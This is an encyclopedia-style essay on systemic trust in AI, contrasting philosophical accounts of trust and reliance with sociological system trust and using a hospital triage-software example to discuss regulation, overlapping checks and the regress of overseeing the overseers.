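# Systemic trust in AI: trust based on regulation, oversight and incentives

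## Reliance, goodwill and trust in systems

Systemic trust in AI is trust in an AI system based on beliefs about what keeps its performance in check, such as testing, regulation and the threat of lawsuits. It does not require believing that the system cares about the person who depends on it. The idea draws on two largely separate literatures. Philosophers have mostly written about trust between people, and several conclude that it is impossible to trust a machine. Sociologists have written for decades about trust in money, medicine and other large systems in which no single person's character matters much.

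Suppose a patient with a persistent cough has a chest scan at a large hospital. Before anyone looks at the scan, triage software gives it an urgency score that sets its place in the radiologist's queue. A low score can leave the scan waiting for days, and if the software has missed a collapsed lung, the delay harms the patient. The patient and the doctor who ordered the scan both accept the order of the queue, although neither can inspect the software. The manufacturer keeps the code private, and even with the code, the doctor would find millions of numerical settings and no readable rule.

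The patient may be trusting the doctor, the hospital that bought the software, the manufacturer, the regulator that permitted the sale, or the software itself. Or the patient may have none of these in mind and just assume that nobody would let a hospital use something that did not work.

### Reliance and goodwill

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do what one needs. *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Richard Holton's view that relying on an event means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do despite having doubts. The patient relies on the triage software just by going home and waiting for a call. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

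Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance by goodwill, the trustee's concern for the interests of the person who depends on them. In one example, somebody has poisoned goods on a food shop's shelves, and customers with no other shop keep buying there. They may count on new security guards to deter another poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep him careful. Baier considers this only reliance: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." The customers trust the shopkeeper only to the extent that they also count on him not wanting to see them hurt. In practice, the two attitudes often mix.

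Systemic trust rests on deterrents and incentives, such as guards and profits. Baier, who was not writing about machines, classed dependence on these as mere reliance.

On the same account, trusting somebody means accepting that they could do harm without expecting that they will. It also usually means giving them some discretion, because the truster can't specify in advance everything that looking after a child or a secret will require. In the triage case, the patient's health is at stake, and the discretion is over who waits.

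In 1996, Karen Jones added the condition that the truster must not only be optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, but also expect that person to be moved by the very thought that someone is counting on them. This helps explain why people sometimes object to being trusted, since they can mind being counted on even though they would hardly object to a good opinion of their character. In a passage that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones also argued that only things with wills can have goodwill, so people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. On this view, the patient can trust the manufacturer or the regulator in the full sense while merely relying on the software.

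The main evidence for putting the line there is how people react when things go wrong. A ladder's rung snaps, and the person on it is hurt and perhaps furious, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the ladder. A friend who promised to hold the ladder and wandered off to take a phone call has done something else. The friend knew that someone was depending on them, could have stayed, and gave that too little weight. Betrayal is a response to having counted for less than one thought, and nobody ever counted for anything with a ladder. (If the ladder carried a safety mark, some of the anger may find its way to the manufacturer or to the body that issued the mark, and there it no longer seems odd.)

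We can also rely on people in the way we rely on a ladder. Baier mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no complaint against him, because they were relying on his habits and not on any concern he had for them.

The idea that trust is reliance plus goodwill has since met several objections. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Many critics also argue that people trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well. Jones eventually gave up the theory, worrying that "goodwill" either meant friendly feeling, which is too narrow, or stretched to cover any positive motive. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. In Hawley's example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else regularly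 eats the leftovers, which is only reliance. If the colleague has in effect promised to bring tomorrow's lunch, the other person can fairly feel let down when none appears. The triage software has no goodwill and has made no commitments, so neither account explains how it could be trusted. Hawley's account does help explain trust in the hospital, which may have made quite a few commitments.

### The case against trusting AI

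Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) applies these accounts to medicine and begins with two cases. A burglar who has watched a house for a month relies on its owner to leave at nine on Monday. A man with a chronic illness makes an appointment with the GP who has supported him for fifteen years, confident that she can do something about his new pain. Both rely on someone, but it seems wrong to say that the burglar trusts the owner in the way the sick man trusts his GP.

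Hatherley considers the usual accounts of how trust differs from reliance and finds that AI systems do not qualify for trust under any of them. Some accounts require goodwill, or taking another's interests as one's own, and both need motivation, which AI systems lack. If trusting someone instead means judging that they ought to come through, the trustee must be able to bear an obligation and take the blame for failing. When an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. We can therefore rely on an AI system only in the way we rely on the sun to rise. Hatherley worries that if software outperforms doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust instead of someone they can. Hatherley thinks the effect would be small for a mere instrument such as a stethoscope,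 because a doctor interprets what it picks up and the patient trusts the doctor. Triage software is hard to class as such an instrument, because the order of the queue takes effect before any doctor has interpreted anything.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) also concludes that AI cannot be trusted, because it meets only some of the conditions for trust. Someone who trusts another person is confident that they will do a certain thing, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable to what they do, could feel betrayed by them, and expects them to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. An AI system can meet the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability, but it cannot betray anyone or act from either motive. The rational account of trust leaves out betrayal and motive and treats trusting as a calculated prediction. AI easily meets that account's conditions, but Ryan denies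 that the account describes trust. The counterexample, from Nancy Nyquist Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and may call him reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy.

That employer is a harder case for systemic trust than the sun or the ladder. The law affects how he behaves, and the women know that it does, so they seem to have everything a patient could hope for from a well-regulated manufacturer. If their attitude is only reliance, it is difficult to see why the patient's should be anything more.

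Hatherley and Ryan both state limits to their arguments. Hatherley argues only about trust between individuals, and sets aside what medical writers call social trust, the trust that patients have in a hospital or in medicine at large. Ryan allows that people can trust the companies and individuals behind an AI system. For example, eBay's customers rely on its algorithms to show them related products, and may trust eBay itself. Part of the objection to calling AI trustworthy is that people may also come to blame the machine, and hold its developer (the organisation that built it) less responsible.

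Ordinary speech counts against both of them. Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that people readily talk about trusting a maps app or a phone battery. Some philosophers have built accounts of trust that fit this usage, so it remains open whether systemic trust is more than reliance.

### Trust in systems

Sociologists approached trust by asking how people manage to depend on one another in societies too large for everyone to know each other. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, traces the distinction between personal trust and system trust to Georg Simmel and Niklas Luhmann. Money is the standard example of system trust. A trader can accept a banknote from a stranger without any view of the stranger's character, because the trader only has to assume that other people will keep accepting banknotes.

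*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) distinguishes confidence from trust. People have confidence when they don't consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they see a choice and take a risk, for instance by hiring a babysitter they could have done without. After a failure, someone who had confidence blames outside causes, whereas someone who trusted also regrets the decision. Confidence can become trust once people see that they could avoid the relation. Luhmann notes that a visit to the doctor can count either as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice.

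A patient who doesn't know that software sorts the scan queue has, in these terms, only confidence in the hospital. The question of trusting the software first comes up when the patient learns about it and can choose a queue that a human sorts.

In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, Lynne Zucker distinguished three ways that societies produce trust. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, still uses this division. Trust can come from a record of past dealings (process-based), from a shared background such as family or ethnicity (characteristics-based), or from formal structures that vouch for a stranger, such as a professional licence (institution-based). The patient has no past dealings with the triage software and no background in common with it, so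 only institution-based trust is left. The radiologist is a little better off, having watched the queue for some months, although a scan that the software wrongly put at the bottom may go unnoticed for a long time.

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens used the term "abstract systems" to cover money and expert systems, the bodies of technical knowledge that shape the surroundings of people who do not understand them (unrelated to the early AI programs of the same name). Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on the knowledge of architects and builders they have usually never met. People tend to encounter these systems through human representatives, such as an air crew or a doctor, at what Giddens called "access points". When a clinic uses triage software, the patient's access point is the doctor, whose calm manner is some evidence about the doctor but hardly any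 about the software.

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) applied this line of thought to AI. Schneier defines interpersonal trust as trust in someone's intentions, which grows out of morals and reputation. Social trust is trust in the behaviour of strangers, which laws and security technologies make possible. A restaurant diner trusts the health codes more than the cooks and waiters who work under them. A fast-food restaurant that employs teenagers is probably safer than an expensive one, because the company's procedures govern everything they do. One can ask a friend or pay the post office to carry a package across town, but only the post office's system scales to deliveries around the world.

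The sorting is a bit rough, since Schneier files reputation under interpersonal trust but also holds that corporations behave as well as law and reputation force them to. The warning about AI doesn't depend on the sorting. People already mistake companies for friends when they are services, and they will make the same mistake more readily with software that converses. The companies gain from this confusion. Schneier therefore wants governments to regulate the organisations that build and control AI, because he thinks the market will not produce trustworthy AI by itself.

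Schneier describes social trust as "no more than reliability and predictability". This concedes most of Hatherley and Ryan's point but keeps the word "trust", so the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Still, the diner's confidence differs from confidence that the sun will rise, and not only in wording, because it depends on beliefs about inspectors and penalties. It should drop if the diner learns that the inspectors stopped coming last year.

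### Trustworthiness, and trust in the regulator

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property or set of properties that makes a person, system or institution deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. People can also distrust someone who is trustworthy, as when prejudice leads them to disbelieve an honest speaker.

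The Alemi case is at least as much a failure of a system as a failure of trust in a person. Patients do not normally ask to see a psychiatrist's degree, because they assume that somebody has checked it. That assumption was reasonable, given how medical licensing usually works, but it was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when, for example, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy. By those definitions, the patients' trust was arguably justified but certainly not well-grounded. Triage software can put people in the same position if it is certified and the hospital is happy with it, but it ranks patients in the wrong order.

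Trust in an AI system is also easily confused with trust in the body that regulates it. Möllering (2005) argues that trust can rest on institutions, which then become objects of trust themselves. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on social robots almost entirely ignores institutional trust (trust in the institutions themselves), even though institutions design, build and deploy the robots, and some groups trust those institutions far less than others do.

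A person can trust a regulator without trusting the AI it regulates, and vice versa. A patient may think the regulator is honest and competent but distrust the triage software because the regulator examined an earlier version, or used scans from a different make of machine. Another patient may have a low opinion of the regulator but trust the software because she knows that the hospital compares its queue with the radiologists' findings every month and would face a lawsuit if it stopped checking.

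If Jones is right that government bodies can have goodwill, a patient can trust the regulator in something like Baier's sense, believing that the people who work there want patients to come to no harm. That belief can support trust in the software, even though the software has no goodwill. A more sceptical patient will look for checks on the regulator, such as courts, legislators and newspapers, so their trust in the regulator will also be trust in a system.

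## What systemic trust in an AI system consists of

In what *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* calls the standard account of trust, X trusts Y with regard to Z. For example, one patient may trust triage software to put a collapsed lung near the top of the queue, while another trusts it only to keep scans confidential. Systemic trust also depends on why X trusts Y. A person has systemic trust in an AI system for a task when they are willing to depend on it for that task because they believe that a network of factors other than the system's goodwill keeps its performance within acceptable limits.

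Even a patient who thinks only "they must test these things" has a rudimentary form of systemic trust. A radiologist who expects the queue to keep working only because it has worked for six months does not, strictly speaking, because she has no view about what keeps it working. The difference matters when the developer releases a new version. The old version's record gives her little evidence about the new one, whereas a belief that the developer must retest every version, if true, applies to both.

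*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the research literature by who trusts, in what and on what basis, starting from 78 texts that a group of academics and industry specialists had collected. It distinguishes users, subjects and controllers. Users knowingly work with an AI system. Subjects are affected by the system, whether or not they know about it. Controllers build, buy, monitor or regulate it. In the hospital, the radiologist is a user, the patient is a subject, and the manager who chose the software is a controller. A subject usually can't switch the software off, so the patient depends on what the radiologist and the manager do as well as on the software.

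An account of systemic trust should specify what the AI is trusted to do as carefully as who trusts it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that all trust in AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts a model to keep a particular contract, and that discussions of trust must make this contract explicit. The contract can be any behaviour that people expect, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different races. It is also specific to a context, because a model can do well on scans like those in its training data and badly on others. By their definition, a person trusts a model with a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust is involved only if they perceive a risk.

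Whether a model can be trusted can depend on how the contract is worded. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but is more accurate on some kinds of cases than others. Suppose it scores loan applicants, and the loan officer learns which groups it scores accurately. The officer can now trust it for those groups, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Similarly, triage software that misreads scans from portable machines might be safe in a hospital that knows this and keeps those scans out of the queue.

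Trust in an AI system also depends on the people who work with it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, counts a system as trustworthy to the extent that it can be depended on to do its job and avoid doing undesirable things, and its users can be depended on to use it correctly. Tate mentions AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice raised costs without improving detection and left some patients worse off. A patient who knows that triage software passed a laboratory test therefore still needs reason to think that the radiologists use it properly. How sure people need to be also varies. In Tate's example of a self-driving car, a public safety regulator might tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer would.

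The terminology is not settled. The sociologists David Lewis and Andrew Weigert, whom Knowles and Richards (2021) quote in *The Sanction of Authority*, used "system trust" in 1985 to mean trust that official sanctions and safeguards work, above all the legal system. Attoungbre and Fritzsche (2025), in *System trust and AI between second nature and traditional society*, take "system trust" from social systems theory and ask how a society's system trust affects the introduction of new AI devices, in a case study of small-scale farming in Morocco. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the journal *Ergonomics in Design*, is mainly about method and argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and would benefit from more naturalistic methods, which means watching people in real settings. Such methods might pick up any kind of trust, including trust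 unrelated to safeguards.

### The factors and how they connect

An intrinsic factor is a feature of the system itself that affects its performance, and an extrinsic factor is something outside the system that does so. A safeguard is a factor of either kind that somebody means to keep performance within acceptable limits. The triage software might have these:

| Factor | Kind | Main effect | What it needs in order to work |
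|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scans from many makes of machine | Intrinsic | Makes faults rarer | Hospitals that share scans |
| Sending unusual scans straight to a radiologist | Intrinsic | Catches errors | A reliable way to detect unusual scans |
| A cap on how long any scan can wait | Intrinsic | Limits the harm from errors | Enough radiologists |
| The regulator's review before sale | Extrinsic | Catches faults | Good test data |
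| A monthly comparison of the queue with radiologists' findings | Extrinsic | Catches faults after release | Complete records |
| A duty to report serious errors | Extrinsic | Catches faults across hospitals | Staff who notice errors and report them |
| The threat of lawsuits | Extrinsic | Makes faults rarer | Patients who find out what went wrong |
| Rival products | Extrinsic | Can help or harm | Buyers who can compare accuracy |

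These factors form a network in which each can affect others. Suppose the law obliges hospitals to report serious errors. A radiologist finds a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue, and the hospital reports it. Three other hospitals have sent similar reports, and the regulator's staff notice that all four scans came from portable machines, a pattern that no hospital could have seen in a single case. The regulator asks the developer how the software performs on portable scans. The developer adds such scans to its tests, finds the fault and retrains the model. The reporting duty, an extrinsic factor, has thus changed an intrinsic one. Intrinsic factors also affect extrinsic ones, because the hospital could write a useful report only if the software kept a log of its scores. If the developer removes the log to save storage, the reports that the law requires will be much less useful.

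Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) treat trustworthiness as a property of a network that includes people, not of the artefact alone. Knowles and Richards similarly argue that a biased component can belong to a trustworthy system if the people who install it allow for the bias, for instance by telling staff to ignore predictions below a certain confidence level. A system can also have faults even when one of its components works perfectly.

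Some of the regulation, oversight and incentives that systemic trust depends on are missing or weak. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the views of an international panel of experts, calls for regulation to clarify who is legally responsible for specific errors. While this is unclear, the hospital and the developer can each hope that the other will pay, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on both.

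Other links do harm, as in an example the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave in the BBC's Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002). If a hospital can shorten its waiting lists faster by concentrating on certain procedures, it has a reason to do so even when other procedures should take medical priority. A target for the average time to read a scan could distort triage in the same way, since the easiest way to meet it might be to read the quick scans first.

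Some factors make faults rarer, and others catch the faults that occur anyway. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) surveys how societies control people and organisations that others must trust without knowing them. These controls include procedural rules, restrictions on who may enter a trade, policing, and insurance-like arrangements. Rules and entry restrictions mostly make faults rarer, and policing mostly catches them. Insurance compensates the patient after the harm, and it improves the software only if insurers charge careless developers more.

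The distinction affects how to read the evidence. If a hospital reports only two serious errors in a year, the software may be very good, or the staff may be missing most of its errors. The number of reports isn't enough to tell which, and a hospital that starts looking harder will probably find more errors even if the software hasn't changed.

The timing of a safeguard also matters. The monthly comparison may reveal a fault and help later patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose collapsed lung went unread in the first week. The cap on waiting time could help that patient even if nobody discovered the fault.

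Jacovi and colleagues use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently, for sources of evidence. A person gains intrinsic trust by understanding how a model reasons and finding that it reasons as it should, as one might believe a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves in tests or in use, as one might believe a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Good training is an intrinsic factor, but most people's evidence of it will be extrinsic in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it will come from test results. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adapts their distinction and says that proper regulation, an extrinsic factor, supports what it calls extrinsic trustworthiness, which makes the two usages easier to confuse.

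### Several checks on the same fault

People who trust a regulated product may assume that if one check misses a fault, the next will catch it. Extra checks help less if they tend to miss the same faults.

Take an invented example. A developer produces 1,000 versions of some software over the years, and 100 of them (10%) have a serious fault. The developer's own tests catch 70% of the faulty versions, which leaves 30. An outside certifier, a body that checks systems against a standard, catches 60% of those and leaves 12. The hospital's trial run catches half of the 12. Six faulty versions reach patients, or 0.6% of all versions. If *p* is the share of versions with a serious fault and *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* are the shares that the three checks catch, the share that slips through is

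*p* × (1 − *c₁*) × (1 − *c₂*) × (1 − *c₃*) = 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.006.

This multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, so that a fault that gets past the developer is no harder than any other for the certifier to find. Now suppose that all three organisations use the same test scans, and that these include none from portable machines. In a fifth of the faulty versions, the fault affects only portable scans, so none of the checks can detect it. Those 20 versions all get through. The other 80 face the three checks as before, and 4.8 of them get through on average. The total is 24.8 versions in 1,000, or 2.48%, about four times as many. If *s* is the share of faults that the shared test data hides from every check, the formula becomes

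*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c₁*) × (1 − *c₂*) × (1 − *c₃*)] = 0.10 × [0.20 + 0.80 × 0.06] = 0.0248.

A fourth check that catches half of the faults that reach it would cut the first figure from 0.6% to 0.3%. If it used the same scans as the other checks, it would cut the second figure only from 2.48% to 2.24%. Adding more such checks could never bring the second figure below 2%, because none of them would cover portable scans. Halving the original fault rate instead would cut the second figure from 2.48% to 1.24%, since better design and training can prevent even faults that no check would find. New test data that halved the blind spot would cut it from 2.48% to 1.54%.

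The overlap is also hard to detect from outside. With the blind spot, the three checks would catch 56%, 48% and 40% of all faulty versions alone. An analyst who measured these rates correctly but multiplied as though the checks were independent would conclude that 1.37% get through, little more than half the true figure. Real checks also overlap less neatly, because some faults are merely harder for everyone to find.

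When organisations share test data, its flaws can mislead all of them. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people can rely on test data only if the labels are correct, the examples are representative, conditions don't change much over time, and the measure captures what people want from the model. If all three organisations in the example judged the software by its average accuracy, they could all pass a version that does badly on collapsed lungs, because these are a small fraction of the scans. Collecting separate scans would not help, because the mistake is in the measure. Common standards can also lead all three to miss the same problem, for example if the document they follow doesn't cover portable machines.

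### Rules, roles and visible sanctions

Few patients could work out such figures for a real product, and most would not know which products to work them out for. Knowles and Richards start from this problem. They argue that the public is mostly subject to AI without choosing it, often without noticing, and can't assess the systems one by one. They think people can instead form a view of "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that AI organisations have to follow and the means of enforcing them, not the organisations themselves.

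"Systemic trust in AI: trust based on regulation, oversight and incentives" takes its account of what holds such an institution together from Anthony Giddens, a sociologist of abstract systems. Giddens divides social structure into legitimation, domination and signification. Legitimation covers norms and values, which people see in action when somebody is punished for breaking a rule. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the rules lose their standing. Domination mostly means that people in certain roles have the authority and resources to act, such as an auditor who can demand a developer's records. Trust is stronger when other parts of the system check that power, so that nobody has to rely on the power-holder's benevolence. Signification is a shared language. A "trustworthy AI" label communicates very little if every company means something different by it.

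The public sees all this through the behaviour of the institution's representatives, which Knowles and Richards call facework. They recommend that regulators and companies publicly acknowledge when they detect a harmful AI system and discontinue it. They warn against hiding failures and against having many organisations that each certify themselves. A patient who reads that the regulator withdrew another company's triage software probably should trust that software less, but has also learned that the regulator can find faults and act on them.

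Knowles and Richards' proposal relies heavily on documentation. Developers would record facts about a system in a standard form, and outside auditors would use these records to decide whether it is acceptable. Past decisions would form something like case law, so auditors could compare a new system with earlier ones. Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how a model works can erode trust, because it suggests that individuals must judge the technology for themselves. They still want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court. The public needs to know that someone with the right skills can examine a system and has the power to act on what they find.

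The argument is theoretical. Knowles and Richards hold that the public distrusts AI because it knows these structures are missing, but they offer no experiment or survey that separates this cause from others they mention, including science fiction, exaggerated marketing and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political uses of Facebook data. The model also explains why people trust AI better than it explains whether they should. A regulator can announce fines and give press conferences while missing most of what goes wrong. Knowles and Richards reply in effect that having to earn the public's trust makes organisations more trustworthy, but this works only if the public can tell good enforcement from enforcement that is only for show. Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, in *The stuff we swim in*, argue that regulation alone will not lead to justifiable trust in AI.

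### Grounds for believing in the safeguards

A patient who trusts the software because of the regulator needs some reason to believe that the regulator does its job. If the reason is that a parliamentary committee supervises the regulator, the patient needs a reason to trust the committee, and the same question can be asked about each further overseer. O'Neill asks it about auditors, examiners and the police, and concludes that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, so at some point people have to trust.

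Shapiro describes the same regress in terms of the guardians, who are themselves trustees and can abuse their position. When trust fails, people often respond by trusting somebody new. If the triage software fails and the hospital hires an outside auditor to reassure its patients, the patients then have to trust the auditor as well, so the regress continues even if the auditor is worth having.

Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, answers that reputation keeps institutions honest, through the same social forces that lead strangers to cooperate. The people being guarded also guard the guardians, which turns the chain into a loop where the regulator watches the developer and the public watches the regulator. This can work in a village where everyone sees what the guardian does. But few people see how a regulator reviews triage software, so the regulator's reputation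 will depend on journalists, courts and researchers, who may all rely on the same documents. If the developer wrote those documents, the loop has the same weakness as the three checks that shared their test scans.

O'Neill responds that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that they don't need it where they have proof. That seems right, and it lowers the standard a patient has to meet. The patient needs better grounds for trust than they would have if the safeguards were a sham, but doesn't need an endless chain of guardians. Trust is warranted when the beliefs that support it are true and the person has adequate evidence for them.

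Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust causally, as trust that results from the model's trustworthiness. If a doctor trusts a tool because of its attractive screen design, the trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent, because it would be just as strong if the tool were bad. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in a model, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust rises when the model improves or falls when it gets worse, the more of it was warranted.

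Systemic trust would often fail this test if the researchers measured too soon. If someone degraded the triage software overnight, patients would trust it just as much in the morning. But if the safeguards work, the hospital will find the problem at the next monthly comparison and warn people or withdraw the software. Systemic trust can adjust to changes in the software's quality only as fast as the safeguards detect them, so patients have reason to ask how long a fault could go unnoticed. If a new version came out every week, a monthly comparison would always be out of date.

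Direct evidence about safeguards is the best basis for systemic trust, and some people have it. The radiologist can see whether the monthly comparison takes place and whether anything changes afterwards. A member of the public may know of a product that the regulator withdrew. Jacovi and colleagues consider data from actual use the most representative kind of evidence about a model, but nobody controls which cases occur, and the right answer to some of them may never be known. A separate test set can be designed to answer one question, such as whether the software ranks men and women equally well, but it will look less like the hospital's real queue.

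Most people depend on testimony instead. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* accepts that a patient who can't assess a system may rely on a formal criterion such as regulatory approval, provided that suitable trials support it. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, an interview study in health care, several clinicians said that they would trust a model more if a respected institution endorsed it. One reported that patients were far more willing to trust AI from a government agency than from a technology company. The study calls this a rational heuristic that may not always be reliable. People who use it assume that the endorser has appraised the tool properly. But hospital B might adopt software because hospital A showed interest in it, and hospital A might then adopt it because hospital B did, without either hospital appraising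 it.

Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert who vouches for an AI system may also bear none of the risk. Tate describes a case in which insiders did bear it. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. As Tate says, this was irrelevant to regulators, since they learned nothing about the aircraft from it. But it gave passengers some evidence that the people in charge believed their own assurances, though those assurances could still have been wrong.

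Being told that a system is approved may also persuade some people less than others. According to *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, news of an approval does much less to persuade clinicians than a demonstration, in the place where they work, of what the system does and why. A radiologist can follow that demonstration and perhaps spot a weakness, but few patients could.

Default trust is the trust people have before they look for reasons. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes three forms of trust that Andrea Ferrario and two co-authors distinguish. "Simple trust" is a willingness to rely on something without assessing it, and "reflective trust" follows an assessment of how reliable it is. In "paradigmatic trust", a person no longer assesses the thing because earlier assessments and experience have shown it to be reliable. A radiologist may move from reflective to paradigmatic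 trust over a few months, while the patient probably starts with simple trust and stays there. According to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose account Viehoff discusses, trust differs from mere reliance because a person who trusts a thing has stopped checking on it, whereas one can rely on a thing while constantly checking on it.

It is easy to overestimate how many people trust by default. O'Neill observes that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of whether they trust. A patient who goes home to wait for a call may trust the queue, or may have no other hospital to go to.

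Default trust does not supply evidence either, but it lets people get on with their lives. Whether it is reasonable depends largely on whether they would hear if something went wrong. If hospitals must report serious errors, someone compares the reports, and the press can read them, a patient who has never heard of a scandal about triage software has some reason to think it safe. If nobody counts the errors, the patient should expect to hear nothing whether the software is good or bad.

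## Whether systemic trust is more than reliance

An actuary is setting the premium for a hospital's liability insurance. She reads how the regulator reviews the hospital's triage software, how often the hospital checks the software's queue against the radiologists' findings, and what a missed collapsed lung would cost in court. She concludes that serious errors will be rare and sets a low premium. A patient in the waiting room may believe the same things. The actuary has only made a prediction, so it is hard to see why the patient's attitude should count as anything more.

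This is the main objection to calling systemic trust a kind of trust. It assumes that trust requires something from the trustee besides good performance, such as goodwill, and that safeguards affect only performance. If both assumptions are right, extra inspectors give the patient better grounds for a prediction but don't turn that prediction into trust. An example that Ryan took from Nancy Potter also supports the objection. In it, an employer treats women well only because he fears the law.

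Some philosophers accept the objection. Others argue that trust does not need goodwill, or that the people around the software can supply it.

### Trust as a reason to act

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the philosopher Pepijn Al supports the objection by asking what trust is for. Al builds on Karen Jones's work and sees trust as a way of coping with our dependence on other people. Someone who tells a friend a secret signals "I'm counting on you", and a trustworthy friend treats this as an extra reason to keep quiet, though not always a decisive one. Trusting the friend therefore makes the secret a little safer. But relying on a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's algorithm doesn't make it recommend better videos. Al concludes that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

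Al thinks that people can trust dogs and institutions, because both can respond to trust. But Al holds that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust cannot be trustworthy, "even if this hospital delivers perfect care". Here Al clearly disagrees with defenders of systemic trust. If good safeguards produce the perfect care and will keep producing it, a patient seems to have every reason for systemic trust.

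One reply to Al is that people often trust someone who will never know about it. A patient may trust the technician who analyses her blood, although the technician doesn't know her name. Al could answer that the technician knows patients in general are counting on the laboratory, and that this knowledge can motivate a person but not a machine. Chatbots complicate this answer slightly because typing "I'm counting on you" can change what a chatbot writes. But the chatbot would write the same thing for a user who typed those words without meaning them, so it is responding to the words rather than the trust.

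Al's practical concern is responsibility. Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not change its future routes, but blaming its developers might. Al therefore wants people to trust the developers of AI and the organisations that use it, and to hold them responsible when they fail. This is compatible with much of what systemic trust involves, as long as the trust is in people.

### Obligations that come from functions

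Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They deny that it requires goodwill or any other psychological trait. Software can't make promises, but it has functions, and a thing's function sets a standard for how it ought to work. For example, regardless of anyone's attitudes, a heart is malfunctioning if it beats at the wrong rate.

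An artefact can have a design function, which comes from what its designers intended, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because past knives helped people by cutting things, which is partly why knives still exist. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours. The program works as designed, but cancer-diagnosis programs exist partly because they recognise tumours, so it fails an obligation that comes with being that kind of program. The example also counts against extending Katherine Hawley's commitment account of trust to AI, because if a program's commitments came from its design, this program would be keeping all of them.

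On this account, a program is more trustworthy at a task the closer it comes to having the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations in that task. Whether it is trustworthy overall depends on which tasks matter in the context and how strong the disposition has to be for each. Simion and Kelp use this to explain why no single list of requirements suits all AI. A credit-scoring system plausibly ought to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may owe patients much less explanation, since most would understand little of it.

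In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to critics, Kelp and Simion answer the objection by distinguishing between expecting that something will happen and expecting it in the stronger sense that it ought to happen. They return to Hawley's example of the leftover lunch, which co-workers can predict but no norm requires. A norm does apply to diagnostic software, so its users can expect correct results in the stronger sense. If betrayal means failing an expectation of that kind, then AI can betray people. If AI can't betray anyone, Kelp and Simion would rather give up the link between trust and betrayal, because people ordinarily say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one.

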